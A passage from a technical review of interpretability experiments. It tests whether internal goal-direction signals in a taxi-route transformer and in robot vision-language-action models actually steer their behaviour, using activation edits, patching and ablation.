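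A slope of 1 means that the heading changes by the same angle as the edited direction. If the goal is 37 degrees to the agent's right and the researcher rotates the signal 20 degrees left, the agent should turn 17 degrees right. A slope of 0 suggests that the signal is a copy or a readout that the agent doesn't use to steer. A slope of 0.6 would suggest that the agent also uses other information, such as a view of the goal. If small rotations have no effect and larger ones abruptly switch the agent from turning right to turning left, the edit is probably acting on a choice between two actions. Recording only whether the agent went left isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

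*World Modeling in Transformers* has come closest to running this test, using a taxi-route transformer. The model receives an origin, a destination and the moves so far, and chooses among eight compass directions on a map of Manhattan. The paper sorts the model's states into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination. It then combines the groups' average activity into two axes, one weighted by the cosine of the bearing and the other by its sine. On new rides, the angle of a state's projection onto these axes gave the bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees. The paper calls this signal the goal compass.

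At each move, the researchers removed the compass's current reading and added one of 16 chosen bearings. After up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction of travel differed from the chosen bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees, which happens to equal the decoding error. The best available 12-move routes missed by only 1.0 degree, so most of the error didn't come from the street layout. The taxi followed a range of imposed directions, which is much stronger evidence that the goal direction drives its heading than a switch between left and right would be.

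At the standard strength, however, the researchers added a pattern as large as all the rest of the activity combined. They measured alignment on a scale where 1 means travelling exactly in the chosen direction and 0 means travelling at right angles to it. Alignment was 0.83 at a quarter of the standard strength, 0.92 at the standard strength and 0.51 at double. The compass therefore steers the taxi even with a much weaker edit, but too strong an edit disrupts the steering. Bush and colleagues found a similar limit in Sokoban, where edits failed if they were too weak or too strong.

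Removing the compass cut the taxi's success rate from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, but at least 99.5% of its moves were still legal. Removing two random axes had almost no effect. The effect of removing the compass was more specific than the general collapse in performance that Li and Liu observed when they disturbed their agent's memory, because the taxi navigated worse but could still follow streets.

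For destinations three to six moves away, it still succeeded 68% of the time. Part of this may be luck, because a ride counted as a success if it passed through the destination at any point in up to 128 moves. Researchers could estimate that share by giving the intact model a false destination and counting how often it passes through the real one.

The goal compass therefore meets both conditions for being upstream. It also passes the drive test for a comparator, because the researchers changed the direction signal itself rather than the taxi's recorded position or its destination. It probably isn't just a record of the next move, because the model learned from random walks, in which many moves lead away from the destination.

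No sensor gives the model this bearing, so the model has to derive it from the destination and its own position. That doesn't show that it subtracts one from the other. Researchers could run the shift test by changing the model's representation of the taxi's position at layer 11, as in the earlier experiment, and checking whether the bearing represented at layer 16 changes as it does when they move the destination in the opposite direction.

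A signal separate from the goal direction controls when the taxi stops. This signal distinguished being at the destination from being elsewhere with 100% accuracy on held-out states. Adding it when the taxi was far from the destination made "stop" the model's top choice in 98.3% of cases. The network therefore represents direction and arrival at least partly separately.

### Robots and vision-language-action models

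A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers have edited several such models since 2025, but none of the following experiments rotated a goal direction through a series of angles.

Some edits change how a robot moves rather than where it goes. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) tested edits meant to make a robot arm carry a toy faster or slower. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) added behaviour patterns to navigation models that follow written directions, and used them to help robots recover in unfamiliar real-world settings. Strengthening a pattern produced more of the behaviour rather than a larger angle.

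*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measured changes in destination on a continuous scale. The researchers studied three models that control robot arms. They patched in activity from runs in which the requested object was somewhere else, and measured how far the planned movement shifted towards the other object:

E = ⟨patched − original, reference − original⟩ / ‖reference − original‖².

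Here each term is a planned path, and the reference is the path the robot plans when the instruction names the other object. E is 0 if the patch doesn't move the path toward the reference and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. In the MolmoBot model, patching the connection from one of the 36 layers gave an E above 0.5, and patching three adjacent layers gave almost 0.7. A count of completed switches could have missed such partial effects, which is a reason to repeat the GPT-OSS-20B experiment with a continuous measure.

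Cutting the movement component's connections to other layers supported the same conclusion. MolmoBot succeeded in 46.7% of trials when that component read only layers 23 to 25, compared with 46.9% for the full model. It succeeded in 44.5% when the researchers kept only layer 24 and briefly retrained the model, but in 17.8% with only layer 12. Layers 23 to 25 evidently carry what the arm needs to reach the object. But the patches replaced everything passing through a layer, so they don't separate the effect of the target's direction from that of its position or the planned movement.

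*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found that a readable direction had almost no influence on which way person-following robots turned. The study simulated bumps that turned a robot until the person it was following left its view. The direction of the bump indicates which way the robot should turn to find the person again, and linear probes could read this direction from the internal activity of three models. Yet after a sudden bump, the robots turned back the right way only slightly more often than chance. They found the person significantly more often when a simple program with access to the true direction controlled the turn.

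To measure the signal's influence, the researchers created a mirrored version of each bump and copied activity from the mirrored run into the original. They then calculated

M = Σ sign(D)·Δ / Σ|D|,

where D is the change in the robot's turn when the bump is mirrored, and Δ is the change produced by the patch alone. Copying the whole state just before the decision gave an M of 73% to 100% in the later layers. Copying only the decoded direction gave less than 3% at every layer. Erasing that direction changed the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point. The turn depended mainly on where the person appeared in the image.

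This signal represents the robot's own rotation, not the goal direction. The experiments tested only a linear version of it, so a non-linear one could still matter. Within those limits, the result is a clear case of a signal that can be read out but is not used, because the experiments also showed that the information would have helped and that replacing the whole state changed the turn.

Zlotnikov and colleagues later fine-tuned one of the models to write down its own motion and the person's side before choosing an action. Swapping "left" and "right" in those statements reversed its first turn after a sudden bump in 68% to 84% of cases. The linear direction inside the network still accounted for less than 1% of the effect. The model had learned to use the information through its written text rather than through the direction the probe had found.
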